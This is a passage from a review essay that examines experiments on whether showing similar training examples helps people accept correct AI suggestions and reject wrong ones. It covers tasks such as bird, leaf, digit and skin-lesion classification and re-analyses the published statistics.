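Even if the examples helped people reject wrong suggestions in this experiment, a working system's examples might not help as much. The researchers took each example from the true rank of the suggested bracket, so when the model suggested a poor bracket, the example was poor too. If the model wrongly suggests E over B and shows D, the participant can see that B is lighter than D and bends less, which is a good reason to doubt the suggestion. A real model that mistook E for a first-rank design would probably choose an example from the designs it considered first-rank, such as C, and the participant would not have this clue.

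For arbitrary suggestions, the example had the same rank as both brackets, so it supported the rejected bracket as much as the suggested one. The example could not have improved those choices, because neither bracket was the right answer.

The experiment also lacked a group that received a description of the procedure. One participant wrote that there is no concise way to explain why an optimisation algorithm did what it did, but non-dominated sorting can be explained in a few sentences. Including such a group could have shown whether the example was a poor substitute for a description or whether no explanation would have mattered. A description might well have changed little, since letting people see how the program found its case did not alter ratings in the pub experiment by Gates and colleagues. But the engineers would have learned from it that the model gave strength no priority, and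 they could have allowed for that.

### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

Nandy and colleagues write that they found no evidence that the example affected decisions. This is accurate, but weaker than saying that the example had no effect.

There were about 28 people in each group, and each saw six wrong suggestions, which makes about 170 decisions per group. If both groups truly rejected 75% of wrong suggestions, chance alone would still produce some difference between them. In 95% of such experiments, the difference would be less than about 9 percentage points in either direction:

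$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{170}+\frac{0.75\times0.25}{170}}\approx0.09$$

This calculation treats every decision as independent, but one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so the real margin is probably wider. Even if the decisions were independent, an example would have to change the rate at which people reject wrong suggestions by about 13 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For right suggestions, of which each person saw 15, the change would have to be about 8 points.

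Many useful explanations would have smaller effects than that. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the explanations in words raised acceptance of correct advice by less than five points. The bracket experiment would probably have missed an effect that small.

The study could have detected a large effect of the example. In 2023, people were more likely to follow a suggestion when the suggested bracket was on the left of the screen (p = 0.002), with odds about 2.2 times as high as on the right. At those odds, someone who followed 75% of suggestions on the right would follow about 87% on the left. The left-right comparison is more sensitive because each person saw suggestions on both sides, but an equally strong effect of the example on correct suggestions would probably have shown up as well.

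In both experiments, choices varied more from one pair of brackets to another than from one person to another, so adding participants would not solve every problem. In 2021, people rejected 83% of wrong suggestions and followed 73% of right ones. This difference was significant when the researchers compared each person's averages (p = 0.02), but not in the statistical model that allowed for differences between pairs, so the six pairs with wrong suggestions may simply have been easier. In 2023, both groups judged the same pairs, which makes the comparison between groups fairer. But the researchers tested only one example per pair, and different examples for the six wrong suggestions might have given a different result.

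To show that an example makes no practical difference, researchers would have to choose the smallest effect that would matter and then collect enough data to rule it out. Ruling out a five-point change in how often people reject wrong suggestions would take more than 200 people per group, if each person saw six wrong suggestions and the example had no effect. Showing each person more wrong suggestions would reduce that number, but it could change how people treat the model. Nandy and colleagues kept wrong suggestions to a fifth of the trials because an earlier study had found that engineering designers quickly lose confidence in an assistant that is usually wrong.

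## Whether same-class examples change which suggestions people accept

In the bracket experiment, showing a single same-class example had no detectable effect on which suggestions engineers followed. Other experiments found clearer effects, though not always in the same direction. They test the question less directly because nearly all of them showed two or more examples together, often including one from another class.

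### Following insulin advice more often

Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, asked 45 people to imagine that they had diabetes and had to take either more or less insulin than usual. For each choice, participants read three facts about the day, such as the temperature or their planned exercise, and saw a suggestion from a fictitious system. One group saw no explanation, another saw an "if... then" rule, and the third saw two examples. On a day of 8 degrees, for instance, the system might suggest a lower dose and add that a lower dose had proved right the day before, at 7 degrees, and a normal dose two months earlier, at 31 degrees. Participants in this group therefore saw a same-class example together with one from a different class.

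The system was right two thirds of the time, which participants learned during 18 practice choices with feedback. The researchers analysed the next 30 choices. People who saw examples followed the system significantly more often than people who saw no explanation (p < 0.001). So did people who saw rules (p = 0.049), after the researchers excluded one person who had followed only a third of the suggestions. Neither examples nor rules significantly improved accuracy.

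Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that the explanations persuaded people to follow even incorrect advice. They don't report acceptance of right and wrong suggestions separately, but with only two possible answers, it can be worked out from the other two measures. Each additional right suggestion that people follow adds one to both the number followed and the number of correct decisions. Each additional wrong one adds one to the number followed and takes one from the number correct. Therefore

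$$\text{extra wrong suggestions followed}=\frac{\text{rise in suggestions followed}-\text{rise in correct decisions}}{2}$$

If people with examples followed six more suggestions out of 30 and made two more correct decisions, then two of the six extra suggestions were wrong. Unless accuracy rises as much as acceptance, people are following more wrong suggestions. In this experiment, acceptance rose clearly, while accuracy rose only slightly and perhaps by chance. It is therefore reasonable to conclude that examples led people to follow more wrong suggestions, although the size of the effect is uncertain with about 15 people in each group.

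An accurate example can mislead people when the system's suggestion is wrong. Some of the system's thresholds were incorrect. For example, people needed a higher dose above 26 degrees, but the system applied this rule only above 31. Suppose it wrongly suggests a lower dose at 28 degrees and cites a 25-degree day when a lower dose was right. The example is true and very similar to the query, so only someone who knew that the correct dose changes between 25 and 28 degrees would see that it doesn't apply.

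In a separate experiment, 45 other people used a system that was always right. Those who had seen examples were no better than those who had seen no explanations at naming the fact that decided the system's advice. People who had seen rules were better at this, but no group was significantly better at predicting the advice.

### Weighing examples against one's own judgement

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud while they used a classifier. Half judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half read short biographies and chose each person's profession from five options. Everyone first judged 16 items alone, then judged them again with the classifier's suggestions. For eight items they also saw scores for each feature, and for the other eight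 they saw the two nearest neighbours from the training data, with each neighbour's true and predicted class.

The classifier was right about five of the eight items in each set. The table combines the two tasks and counts correct decisions.

| | Suggestion right (130 decisions) | Suggestion wrong (78 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, before seeing examples | 88 (68%) | 38 (49%) |
| With the suggestion and two examples | 114 (88%) | 34 (44%) |
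| Alone, before seeing feature scores | 95 (73%) | 31 (40%) |
| With the suggestion and feature scores | 114 (88%) | 16 (21%) |

People accepted exactly as many right suggestions with examples as with feature scores, but fewer wrong ones. When a suggestion was wrong, people who saw examples kept most of their original accuracy. On the income task, which had only two possible answers, people accepted 24 of 39 wrong suggestions with examples and 32 of 39 with feature scores.

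However, every suggestion came with an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether examples protected people from wrong suggestions or feature scores made them more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues think feature scores interfered with people's own judgment. In the biography task, the scores appeared as coloured highlighting on the text, and one participant said they scanned the colours rather than reading. With examples, people could read the item first and form their own opinion.

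People often accepted or rejected a suggestion based on that opinion. One participant rejected a suggestion about a truck driver's income because he knew that some drivers are well paid. People who were unsure looked more closely at the explanation, and if they found nothing wrong with it, they tended to accept the suggestion. Examples sometimes gave them a new idea. One person learned from a neighbouring example that an organisation in the biography was connected with teaching, and changed an answer from "psychologist" to "teacher".

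The most useful information seems to have been the classifier's record on the neighbours. The published counts make it possible to separate the wrong suggestions by how the classifier had done on the two examples:

| Classifier's predictions for the two examples | Wrong suggestions | Correct decisions alone | Correct decisions with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 23 | 15 | 20 |
| One wrong | 22 | 10 | 5 |
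| Both right | 33 | 13 | 9 |

When the classifier had been wrong about both neighbours, people became more accurate. Otherwise, they were misled more often than they were helped. Errors on both neighbours were a reliable warning in this set of items, because whenever they occurred, the classifier's suggestion was also wrong. A display would omit this warning if it gave only the neighbours' true classes or showed only correctly classified cases.

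These numbers are small, and the participants were an unusual group, since 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning. Thinking aloud also probably made everyone study the examples more closely than they otherwise would have.

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) repeated the income task with 14 multimodal language models in place of human participants. In the human results, examples ranked first, no help second and feature scores third. Four models reproduced this order, one matched it except for a tie, and nine swapped one neighbouring pair. This is weak support, because half of all possible orders of three conditions either match the human order or differ from it by one such swap. Like the original study, the repeat had no condition with suggestions but no explanation.

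### Good examples of the wrong bird

Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, included the missing condition and used a larger sample. They asked 274 people to identify the species of bird in 12 photographs, with a reference picture of every species. After each answer, participants saw the suggestion of a classifier that was right for seven of the 12, and could change their answer. One group saw only the suggestion. A second also saw highlighting on the parts of the photograph that had influenced the classifier. A third saw, without labels, the two training photographs that the classifier treated as most similar to the one being identified. The last group saw those photographs with highlighting.

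For 10 of the 12 birds, both examples showed the species the classifier had suggested, so this experiment is a much purer test of same-class examples than the insulin or income tasks. The table uses the two-part measure from Schemmer and colleagues.

| | Switched from a wrong answer to a right suggestion | Kept a right answer despite a wrong suggestion | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
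| Suggestion only | 41.1% | 88.8% | 59.7% → 66.9% |
| Highlighting | 33.1% | 83.7% | 61.4% → 65.5% |
| Two examples | 49.0% | 79.3% | 58.1% → 65.4% |
| Examples with highlighting | 50.4% | 72.7% | 57.8% → 63.4% |

People who saw examples moved towards the suggestion more often, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with people who saw only the suggestion, they were about eight percentage points more likely to accept a correction and about nine points more likely to give up a right answer for a wrong suggestion. The two effects roughly cancelled out, as the suggestions improved accuracy by 7.3 points for people who saw two examples and by 7.2 points for those given no explanation.

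Some differences in the table are not reliable on their own. When Casolin and colleagues combined the two groups that saw examples, the combined group kept their right answers significantly less often than people who saw only the suggestion. The combined group also switched to right suggestions significantly more often than the two groups without examples combined. Anyone who never faced one of these situations was given a score of 50% for it, which pulls the averages somewhat toward 50%.

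The way the program found the examples helps to explain the result. If a network mistakes one species for another, its internal activations for the query resemble those for the wrong species. A search for the closest activations then returns the photographs of the wrong species, out of about 60 in the training set, whose activations are most similar to the query's. A better search may therefore produce more persuasive evidence for the mistake.

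In a second part of the experiment, participants saw only the explanation and guessed which species the classifier had suggested. When the suggestion was wrong and both examples showed the suggested species, people guessed that species 34 percentage points more often from examples than from highlighting. The examples helped people work out what the classifier had suggested, but this did not make them better at rejecting its mistakes.

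### When examples supplied what people lacked

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users' Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?*, found the opposite in an experiment on leaves. Their 33 participants, all staff at an American research laboratory, saw a leaf and a suggested species, and decided whether to follow the suggestion. Each person made 27 decisions in each of eight conditions, and 20 of the 27 suggestions were right. In six conditions, participants also saw training examples, either as photographs or as charts of 14 measured features. The examples included several leaves of the suggested species and usually some similar leaves of other species.

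People followed fewer wrong suggestions when they saw examples, by about one standard deviation (95% interval 0.4 to 1.7). When the examples were photographs, people also rejected fewer correct suggestions, by about 0.4 standard deviations. Charts had no clear effect on how many correct suggestions people rejected. People made much better decisions with photographs than with charts.

Two differences between the experiments may explain why examples helped people judge leaves but not birds. In the leaf experiment, Yang and colleagues told participants after each decision whether the classifier had been right, so people could learn which kinds of resemblance to rely on. Their displays also included examples of other species, so people could see whether the leaf looked more like one of those.

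The effect of examples may depend most on what the comparison group knew. Yang and colleagues chose leaves because most people can't name them. Participants saw one leaf of each species during training, but after that, those without an explanation were given only a name such as "Hazel", while those with examples could also see what hazel looks like. In the bird experiment, everyone had a reference picture of each species from the start, so people without examples could already check a suggestion by eye. Two more pictures of the suggested species did little to help people check it, though they could still make it more persuasive.

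### How much an example could add

This suggests working out what an example could contribute before testing whether it does. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose a way to do that, starting from an ideally rational decision-maker who knows how often every combination of information goes with every outcome. If this person already has the item's features and the classifier's suggestion, an explanation computed from them adds nothing. Such explanations can help real people only because people don't use all the information they have.

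To measure what people have missed, the researchers first record their decisions without the explanation. They then ask how well the ideal decision-maker would do with only those decisions to go on, and how much better with the explanation as well:

$$\Delta=R(\text{human decisions and explanation})-R(\text{human decisions})$$

Here *R* is the best average score anyone could achieve with the information in brackets. If users have already accounted for everything the explanation could reveal, the difference is zero.

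Without an explanation, the user from the opening section accepts 60 right and 20 wrong suggestions out of 100, and rejects ten right and ten wrong ones. That makes 70 correct decisions, and someone who saw only those decisions could not judge more of the suggestions correctly. The app could instead show the nearest same-class example with each suggestion. Some of these examples would be close to the query and others distant.

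| User's decision alone | Example | Right suggestions | Wrong suggestions | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Close | 55 | 10 | Accept |
| Accept | Distant | 5 | 10 | Reject |
| Reject | Close | 8 | 2 | Accept |
| Reject | Distant | 2 | 8 | Reject |

The best decisions are correct 55 + 10 + 8 + 8 = 81 times, so the example could add at most 11 correct decisions. This gain comes entirely from how close the example is, because a same-class example always has the predicted class. A real user gains the 11 only by noticing which examples are distant and treating that as a reason to reject the suggestion.

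Guo, Ustun and Hullman applied the measure to an experiment in Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018). Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive. Each condition had 80 people, who each judged 20 reviews. The classifier was right 87% of the time, while people alone do little better than chance at this task. In the version with examples, participants saw the most similar review from each class, one genuine and one deceptive.

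By this measure, the examples and a heatmap of influential words could each add between about a quarter and two fifths of the useful information that participants had failed to get from the reviews, depending on the explanation. Guo, Ustun and Hullman then estimated how the explanations affected the accuracy of people who could also see the classifier's suggestion. Examples raised accuracy by 8 percentage points (95% interval 4 to 11), and the heatmap raised it by 10. In other experiments, where people judged whether product reviews were positive, most explanations could add almost nothing to what people already knew, and accuracy hardly changed.

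But the gain in the deception task may have little to do with what the examples contained. A heatmap that highlighted words at random raised accuracy by 7 points, almost as much as the examples did. Random highlighting can't help anyone tell a genuine review from a false one, but it may make a suggestion look better supported. People who are close to guessing become more accurate when they follow an 87% accurate classifier more often. Lai and Tan similarly found that explanations raised accuracy about as much as telling people that the classifier was very accurate.

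Such a gain requires few additional acceptances. If people accept more suggestions regardless of whether they are right, each additional acceptance corrects a mistake with probability *p*, the classifier's accuracy, and creates one with probability 1 − *p*. The average gain is 2*p* − 1. For *p* = 0.87 this is 0.74, so 11 more acceptances per 100 suggestions would raise accuracy by about 8 points. The insulin system was right two thirds of the time, so the same 11 acceptances would add less than four points, which is probably too small a gain to detect with 15 people per group. Equally persuasive examples could therefore appear to help in one experiment and not in the other.

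Neither paper's summary figures show how much of the 8 points came from blind acceptance. Lai and Tan found that people trusted the classifier's correct predictions more than its incorrect ones, so acceptance was not completely blind. Crediting the examples with this would require evidence that they widened this gap in trust.

### Medical images

Doctors can use similar images without seeing a classifier's suggestion. In *Saliency-Enhanced Content-Based Image Retrieval for Diagnosis Support in Dermatology Consultation*, Gassner, Barranco Garcia and colleagues (2023) tested a program that searches a collection for images of skin lesions similar to a new one. One specialist and eight trainee dermatologists each diagnosed 100 images, choosing among seven types of lesion. After a day's break, they diagnosed the same images again, this time rotated and shown with the six most similar images from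 the collection, each labeled with its true diagnosis.

Accuracy rose from 62% to 84%, and the number of harmless or less dangerous lesions that readers mistook for melanoma fell by 53%. This is the largest improvement in any of these experiments. But no comparison group diagnosed the images twice without help, so some of the improvement may come from practice or memory.

The labels also worked much like a suggestion. The closest image had the right diagnosis for 95% of moles (67% of the collection) and 81% of melanomas (11%). Across all lesions, a reader who copied the closest image's label would have been right about 90% of the time. The readers' 84% is therefore what one would expect from people who often followed the labels, and doesn't show that they learned to see relevant differences between the images. Readers got no separate suggestion, so the study couldn't measure how often they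 accepted right and wrong ones.

Gassner and colleagues also cite an earlier evaluation of image retrieval in which users tended to prefer seeing a probability for each possible diagnosis. Casolin and colleagues describe another clinical experiment, in which people accepted recommendations about equally often whether they saw examples or feature scores.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman use chest X-rays to illustrate that an informative example may still be redundant. They compared the nearest case with the same predicted class, the nearest case with a different predicted class, and two kinds of feature scores. Both examples contained more information about the patient's condition than the scores did, but none of the four added much to decisions they had derived from radiologists' written reports. Doctors who had read the X-ray well would have little to gain from seeing a similar one, even if they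 used it perfectly.

### When a similar case can reveal an error

Even if convincing examples are somewhat easier to find for right suggestions than for wrong ones, a user may learn little from seeing one. Suppose a classifier is right 70% of the time, and the program finds a convincing example for 95% of its right suggestions and 85% of its wrong ones. By Bayes's rule, the probability that a suggestion with a convincing example is right is

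$$\frac{0.70\times0.95}{0.70\times0.95+0.30\times0.85}\approx0.72$$

A good example should raise the user's confidence from 70% to 72%, which is little reason to change a decision. A poor example is far more informative. It accompanies 5% of right suggestions and 15% of wrong ones, so the probability that such a suggestion is right drops to about 44%. It is therefore a mistake for people to accept more suggestions because of good examples while ignoring poor ones.

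To respond correctly, the user has to see a difference between the example and the query and know that it matters. In the leaf experiment, the shapes were visible, and feedback taught people what to look for. In the deception task, people could read both reviews in full but had little idea which words suggested deception. In the pub problem, nobody may have recorded the difference that matters, in which case comparing the two cases more carefully wouldn't reveal it.

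In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations in words did not help people reject incorrect advice either. People overrode 40.0% of the incorrect advice without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that was not significant.

People must also look at the example long enough to notice a difference. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked 283 people to predict whether students would drop out of university. After giving their own answer, most saw explanations based on feature scores. In 45% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on this step. When the researchers hid an instruction inside one explanation, 87% of the people shown it did not follow it. People also spent about 46% less time on their final decision when the system agreed with their first answer.

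If people treat examples in the same way, they will look least carefully when they have made the same mistake as the classifier. In the trials with examples, participants in Chen and colleagues' think-aloud study shared 40 mistakes with the classifier. They corrected ten of them, and in seven of those ten, they could see that the classifier had been wrong about both neighbours.

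## Whether examples help people notice a classifier's mistakes

In the experiments on acceptance, people mostly made their own decisions and could use or ignore the classifier's suggestion. Other researchers ask people about the classifier directly. In some studies, people see an item and the class the program gave it, and judge whether that class is right. In others, they predict the program's output, a task known as forward simulation. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that researchers have to hide the output during this task so that people can't read the answer off the screen.

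### Misread digits

Kenny, Ford, Quinn and Keane tested nearest-neighbour explanations on handwritten digits in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example* (2021). They used a twin system, which finds a network's training images that the network treats most like the one being classified. Nearly all adults are expert at reading digits, so participants could usually tell when the network was wrong.

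In *Play MNIST For Me!* (Ford, Kenny and Keane, 2020), each person saw 30 digits, of which the network had classified 24 correctly and six wrongly, although its actual success rate was about 99%. People rated how correct and how reasonable each classification was. Showing neighbours did not change the ratings of right classifications, but it led people to rate the wrong ones as more correct, and sometimes as more reasonable.

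Ford and colleagues then ran two more experiments with 349 people. One group saw three neighbours with each digit, while the other saw three unrelated digits with their labels, so both groups had the same amount to look at. The table gives the average ratings of whether the label was correct, from 1 ("I disagree strongly") to 5.

| | Unrelated digits | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong classifications, first experiment | 1.62 | 1.82 |
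| Wrong classifications, second experiment | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Right classifications, first experiment | 4.67 | 4.73 |

Both differences for wrong classifications are significant but small. A rise of 0.2 is equivalent to one person in five giving a rating one point higher. People still recognised the errors. The test also left little room for neighbours to help, because people who saw no neighbours already rated the errors close to the bottom of the scale.

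The researchers also varied the share of errors, using 3%, 30% and 60% in the first experiment and 4%, 12%, 20% and 28% in the second. Trust was highest in the groups that saw the fewest errors and lower above about 4%. In the first experiment it dropped sharply between 3% and 30%, then levelled off. Showing neighbours made individual errors look slightly better but had no significant effect on trust in the system.

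The second experiment used 25 items, so 4% is one error and 12% is three. People's trust therefore seems to depend on whether they have seen one mistake or several, at least in a task as easy as reading digits.

People also rated errors as more correct when they saw more of them. The average rating was 1.23 when 3% of the digits were misclassified, 1.93 at 30% and 1.99 at 60%. Ford and colleagues call this counter-intuitive. One possible explanation is that 3% of a 30-digit set is a single error, and that error happened to be unusually obvious.

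### Understanding an error and excusing it

An example can help a person see what misled the network and still recognize that the answer is wrong, but it can also make the error look acceptable, so the person becomes less sure that it is an error. One network classified a 6 as a 0 because its training data included odd-looking zeros. Seeing those zeros helps a developer understand the mistake, but someone who has to catch wrong answers may be worse off if the zeros make the mistake look acceptable.

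In the two later digit experiments, neighbours led people to rate wrong classifications as more correct but had no significant effect on how reasonable people found them. This suggests that the neighbours made errors look more acceptable. If they had only made errors understandable, people should have rated the errors as more reasonable but no more correct. However, Ford and colleagues suspect that people interpret "reasonable" in different ways, so the lack of a significant effect on that rating is weak evidence.

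A higher correctness rating isn't always a mistake. If three images look like the query and carry the label "0", they are evidence that some people write a zero that way. When a digit is ambiguous, a reader who sees these images should become a little less certain that it is a 6.

*Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* gives the example of a network that classified a photograph of a pot pie decorated with lemons as "lemon". The explanation was a training image of a lemon, and in one version a box marked the matching part of each picture. In the study, 163 people rated how correct 24 misclassifications were, half of them shown with boxes. For the ambiguous errors in one of the two sets of pictures, the boxes raised the average rating from 2.83 to 3.04.

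The paper treats this as an improvement because the pie does have lemon on it, which is fair in that case. But the researchers identified the ambiguous errors from people's ratings after the experiment, and the difference is significant only on a one-tailed test (p = 0.036). Everyone also saw a neighbour with every picture, so the result is about the boxes, not the neighbours.

People may often mistake a plausible explanation for a sign that the prediction is right. *HIVE* (2021) tested four ways of explaining image classifiers, including heatmaps and comparisons with typical examples, with nearly 1,000 participants. Participants found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. When they had to use the explanations to pick the correct prediction out of four, they succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

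### When people don't know which differences matter

In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, Ford and Keane (2022) repeated the digit test with a script that participants couldn't read. They showed 96 English speakers ordinary digits and digits in Kannada, a script used in southern India. For each script, the network had classified 12 images correctly and nine wrongly, and every image came with three neighbours. Before starting on a script, people saw an average image of each digit with its name.

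| | Familiar digits | Kannada digits |
|---|---|---|
| Right classifications recognised as right | Nearly 100% | 90% |
| Wrong classifications recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average correctness rating of wrong classifications | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Average helpfulness rating of neighbours for wrong classifications | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The percentages for correct classifications appear to exclude people who chose the midpoint of the scale, and those for incorrect ones probably do too. If so, people who didn't choose the midpoint judged incorrect Kannada classifications to be correct more often than incorrect. People spent about 15 seconds on each error in both scripts, so they weren't taking extra care with the script they couldn't read.

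People who read ordinary digits know that a 2 may have a loop at the bottom and that an 8 needs a closed loop at the top. Someone new to Kannada digits who sees a small difference between the query and its neighbours can't tell whether it is just handwriting or makes the query a different number. The neighbours look similar to the query because they were selected by the network's own measure of similarity, but people can easily take the resemblance as confirmation that the network's answer is right.

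In Ford and Keane's experiment, people who saw neighbours still missed most of the errors in the unfamiliar script. Ford and Keane conclude that the neighbours did not help, but nobody judged the digits without them, so the experiment can't show whether people would then have missed more errors or fewer.

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports an experiment in which 320 people judged whether a classifier's label for a photograph was right. Some judged photographs of everyday objects and others judged dog breeds. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence, a short definition of the predicted class and three randomly chosen images of it. One group in each task also saw the three training images of that class that were closest to the photograph. The experiment therefore tested how much seeing the closest images helps people who already have some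 idea of what the class looks like.

| | Without neighbours | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Objects: right labels accepted | 85.6% | 89.3% |
| Objects: wrong labels rejected | 60.8% | 63.3% |
| Dogs: right labels accepted | 75.1% | 79.6% |
| Dogs: wrong labels rejected | 41.7% | 33.0% |

With everyday objects, neighbours seemed to help people a little in judging both correct and wrong labels. When the classifier called a bee-eater a lorikeet, for example, the neighbours showed the lorikeet's blue and orange pattern, which the bird in the photograph lacked. With dogs, people who saw neighbours accepted more labels, both correct and wrong. The neighbours of a wrongly labelled dog often belonged to a breed that looked almost identical to the true one. Across all the dog photographs, including those the researchers had altered to fool the classifier, people judged 57.2% of the labels correctly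 with neighbours and 61.7% without, a significant difference.

Half of the unaltered photographs in the experiment had wrong labels, far more than the classifier would normally produce, so Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the results to match the usual mix. After reweighting, people shown neighbours judged 82.9% of the dog labels correctly. This was more than any other group, and more than the 81.1% achieved by accepting the classifier's label whenever its confidence was high enough. The neighbours helped because easy, correctly labelled dogs make up about 71% of the usual mix, and people shown neighbours accepted 97.5% of those labels, compared with 86.7% for people without them. A designer who looked only at overall accuracy would choose to show neighbours, even though they led people to miss more mistakes.

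### Typical neighbours instead of close ones

As with the misidentified birds, the closest neighbours can make a mistake look right. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, propose a six-step method that instead shows images typical of the predicted class. If the query belongs to another class, the contrast should be easier to see.

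1. For each training image, the program finds the patches that matter most to the network. It uses LIME, a method that alters patches in many combinations and records how the prediction changes.
2. For each class, it compares the important patches across 1,000 images and keeps those that recur.
3. It tests each remaining patch with a second method, SAGE, by blanking it out in many images of the class and measuring how much the network's confidence changes. It discards patches that make little difference.
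4. It sorts the patches into seven groups by shape, keeps the highest-scoring patch in each group, and removes any that overlap almost completely.
5. It builds a prototype of the class, an image in which every pixel has the median value of that pixel across all training images of the class.
6. When the network classifies a new image, the program compares training images from the predicted class with the prototype, looking only at the chosen patches. It shows the three that differ least.

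The last step uses the formula

$$L(N)=\rho\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\|M^i\odot(N-P_c)\big\|^2$$

Here *N* is a training image, *P* is the prototype of the predicted class *c*, and *M* is a mask that equals 1 inside a chosen patch and 0 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and ρ is a constant that Ford and Keane set to 1. Suppose images had only three pixels, the prototype was (1, 0, 1), and the only patch covered the first two pixels. A training image of (1, 0, 0) would score 0, because it differs from the prototype only outside the patch. An image of (1, 1, 1) would score 1, so the program would choose the first image over the second.

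The formula doesn't include the query. One part of the paper describes ranking every training image in the class, which would give the same three examples for every query the network assigns to that class. Another part describes re-ranking candidates from an ordinary neighbour search, so the examples could vary. In a test on 100 images, the chosen examples were further from the query than ordinary neighbours (6.87 against 4.92) and closer to the prototype (4.14 against 5.55).

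Ford and Keane compared the two kinds of neighbour on 98 people who judged 36 Kannada digits, half of them misclassified.

| | Closest neighbours | Typical neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness rating of wrong classifications | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Correctness rating of right classifications | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Classifications judged correctly | 65% | 70% |
| Classifications judged incorrectly | 21% | 17% |
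| Seconds per item | 15.68 | 12.93 |

People who saw typical neighbours were better at recognising the classifier's errors and no more doubtful of its correct classifications. The gain was a modest five percentage points, or about two more digits out of 36. They were also faster (p = 0.028), so they did not gain accuracy by taking longer. They may have been faster because they had less to study, if the same examples kept coming back.

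The groups did not differ significantly in trust (p = 0.153), satisfaction or ratings of how helpful the neighbours were. Ford and Keane suggest this may be good, because people were better at judging the classifier without trusting it more. A designer who relied on questionnaires would therefore have found no reason to prefer the typical neighbours.

Typical examples are nearly the opposite of the boundary cases that KLEOR and explanation-oriented retrieval look for. A typical case is less persuasive evidence for the classifier's suggestion, which helps when the suggestion is wrong, but it also makes the cause of the error harder to find. Someone shown three typical zeros beside a 6 that the network classified as a 0 can tell that the network was wrong, but not that odd-looking zeros in the training data caused the error. A developer looking for the cause would still want the closest neighbours.

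A correctly classified digit in unusual handwriting will also look unlike the typical examples, so people might reject it. The average rating of correct classifications did not fall, but people could have rated a few such digits lower without noticeably changing the average. Kannada digits are clean, centred images, and Ford and Keane caution that natural photographs may not yield such clear prototypes. The experiment also had no condition in which people judged the digits without neighbours, and none in which they saw a simple reference chart beside each digit. If the benefit comes from seeing what the class normally looks like, a chart might work just as well.

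### Predicting the classifier's output

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label photographs as related to baseball. Participants completed three rounds of 20 photographs. For each photograph, they gave their own answer, predicted the classifier's, and then learned its actual answer. In the second and third rounds, one group also saw the photograph's four nearest neighbours, which could come from either class. The researchers found these neighbours by compressing 4,096 features from the network into a two-dimensional map and measuring distances on it.

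| Correct predictions out of 20 | Without neighbours | With neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 (nobody saw neighbours) | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| Round 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Round 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The differences in the second and third rounds are significant. But the classifier was right about 14 photographs in every round, so a person who recognised baseball and always expected the classifier to be right would have scored 14. People shown neighbours scored only slightly higher than that by the end, and these scores don't show how many of the classifier's errors they foresaw.

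People seem to have treated the neighbours roughly as votes. Their predictions improved most on photographs whose neighbours mainly belonged to the class the classifier chose, and tended to get worse when few neighbours did.

The neighbours also made people less accurate when they labelled the photographs themselves. In the first round, the group that later saw neighbours labelled 98.9% of the photographs correctly. Their accuracy fell to 92.4% and 93.4% once the neighbours appeared, while the other group stayed at about 98%. On one photograph, only 56% of people with neighbours gave the right label, compared with 99% of those without. This is a stronger form of the effect on misread digits, because people gave wrong answers to a question they could easily answer alone. A display might avoid some of these errors by showing the neighbours only after the person has answered.

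Other experiments suggest that people generally expect a classifier to classify things as they would. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021), eight participants decided whether to certify an AI's diagnoses of a collapsed lung mainly by whether they agreed with the diagnoses.

Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, tried to correct this expectation. They asked 160 people which of two labels a classifier had given each photograph. Some were natural adversarial images, which are unaltered photographs that people recognise easily but the classifier confidently mislabels. One group saw four examples, two for each label. The table converts the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model into the percentage of the classifier's outputs that a typical participant would predict correctly.

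| Classifier's output | No explanation | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, on an adversarial photograph | 26% | 35% |
| Wrong, on an ordinary photograph | 27% | 32% |
| Right, on an ordinary photograph | 97% | 88% |

Examples mostly made people more suspicious of the classifier in general, without making them much better at telling which outputs were wrong. False predictions of an error on correctly classified photographs rose from 3% to 12%, and correct predictions of an error on adversarial photographs rose by about as much. Heatmaps did better, raising correct predictions of an error to 49% and false ones only to 5%.

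*Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, an earlier paper by the same group, tested examples combined with heatmaps. Participants who saw these explanations predicted 44.0% of the classifier's errors, compared with 32.5% for people with no explanation, but only 78.9% of its correct outputs, compared with 85.3%. Overall, they predicted 55.0% of outputs correctly, compared with 49.8%, but the classifier had got two thirds of the test photographs wrong.

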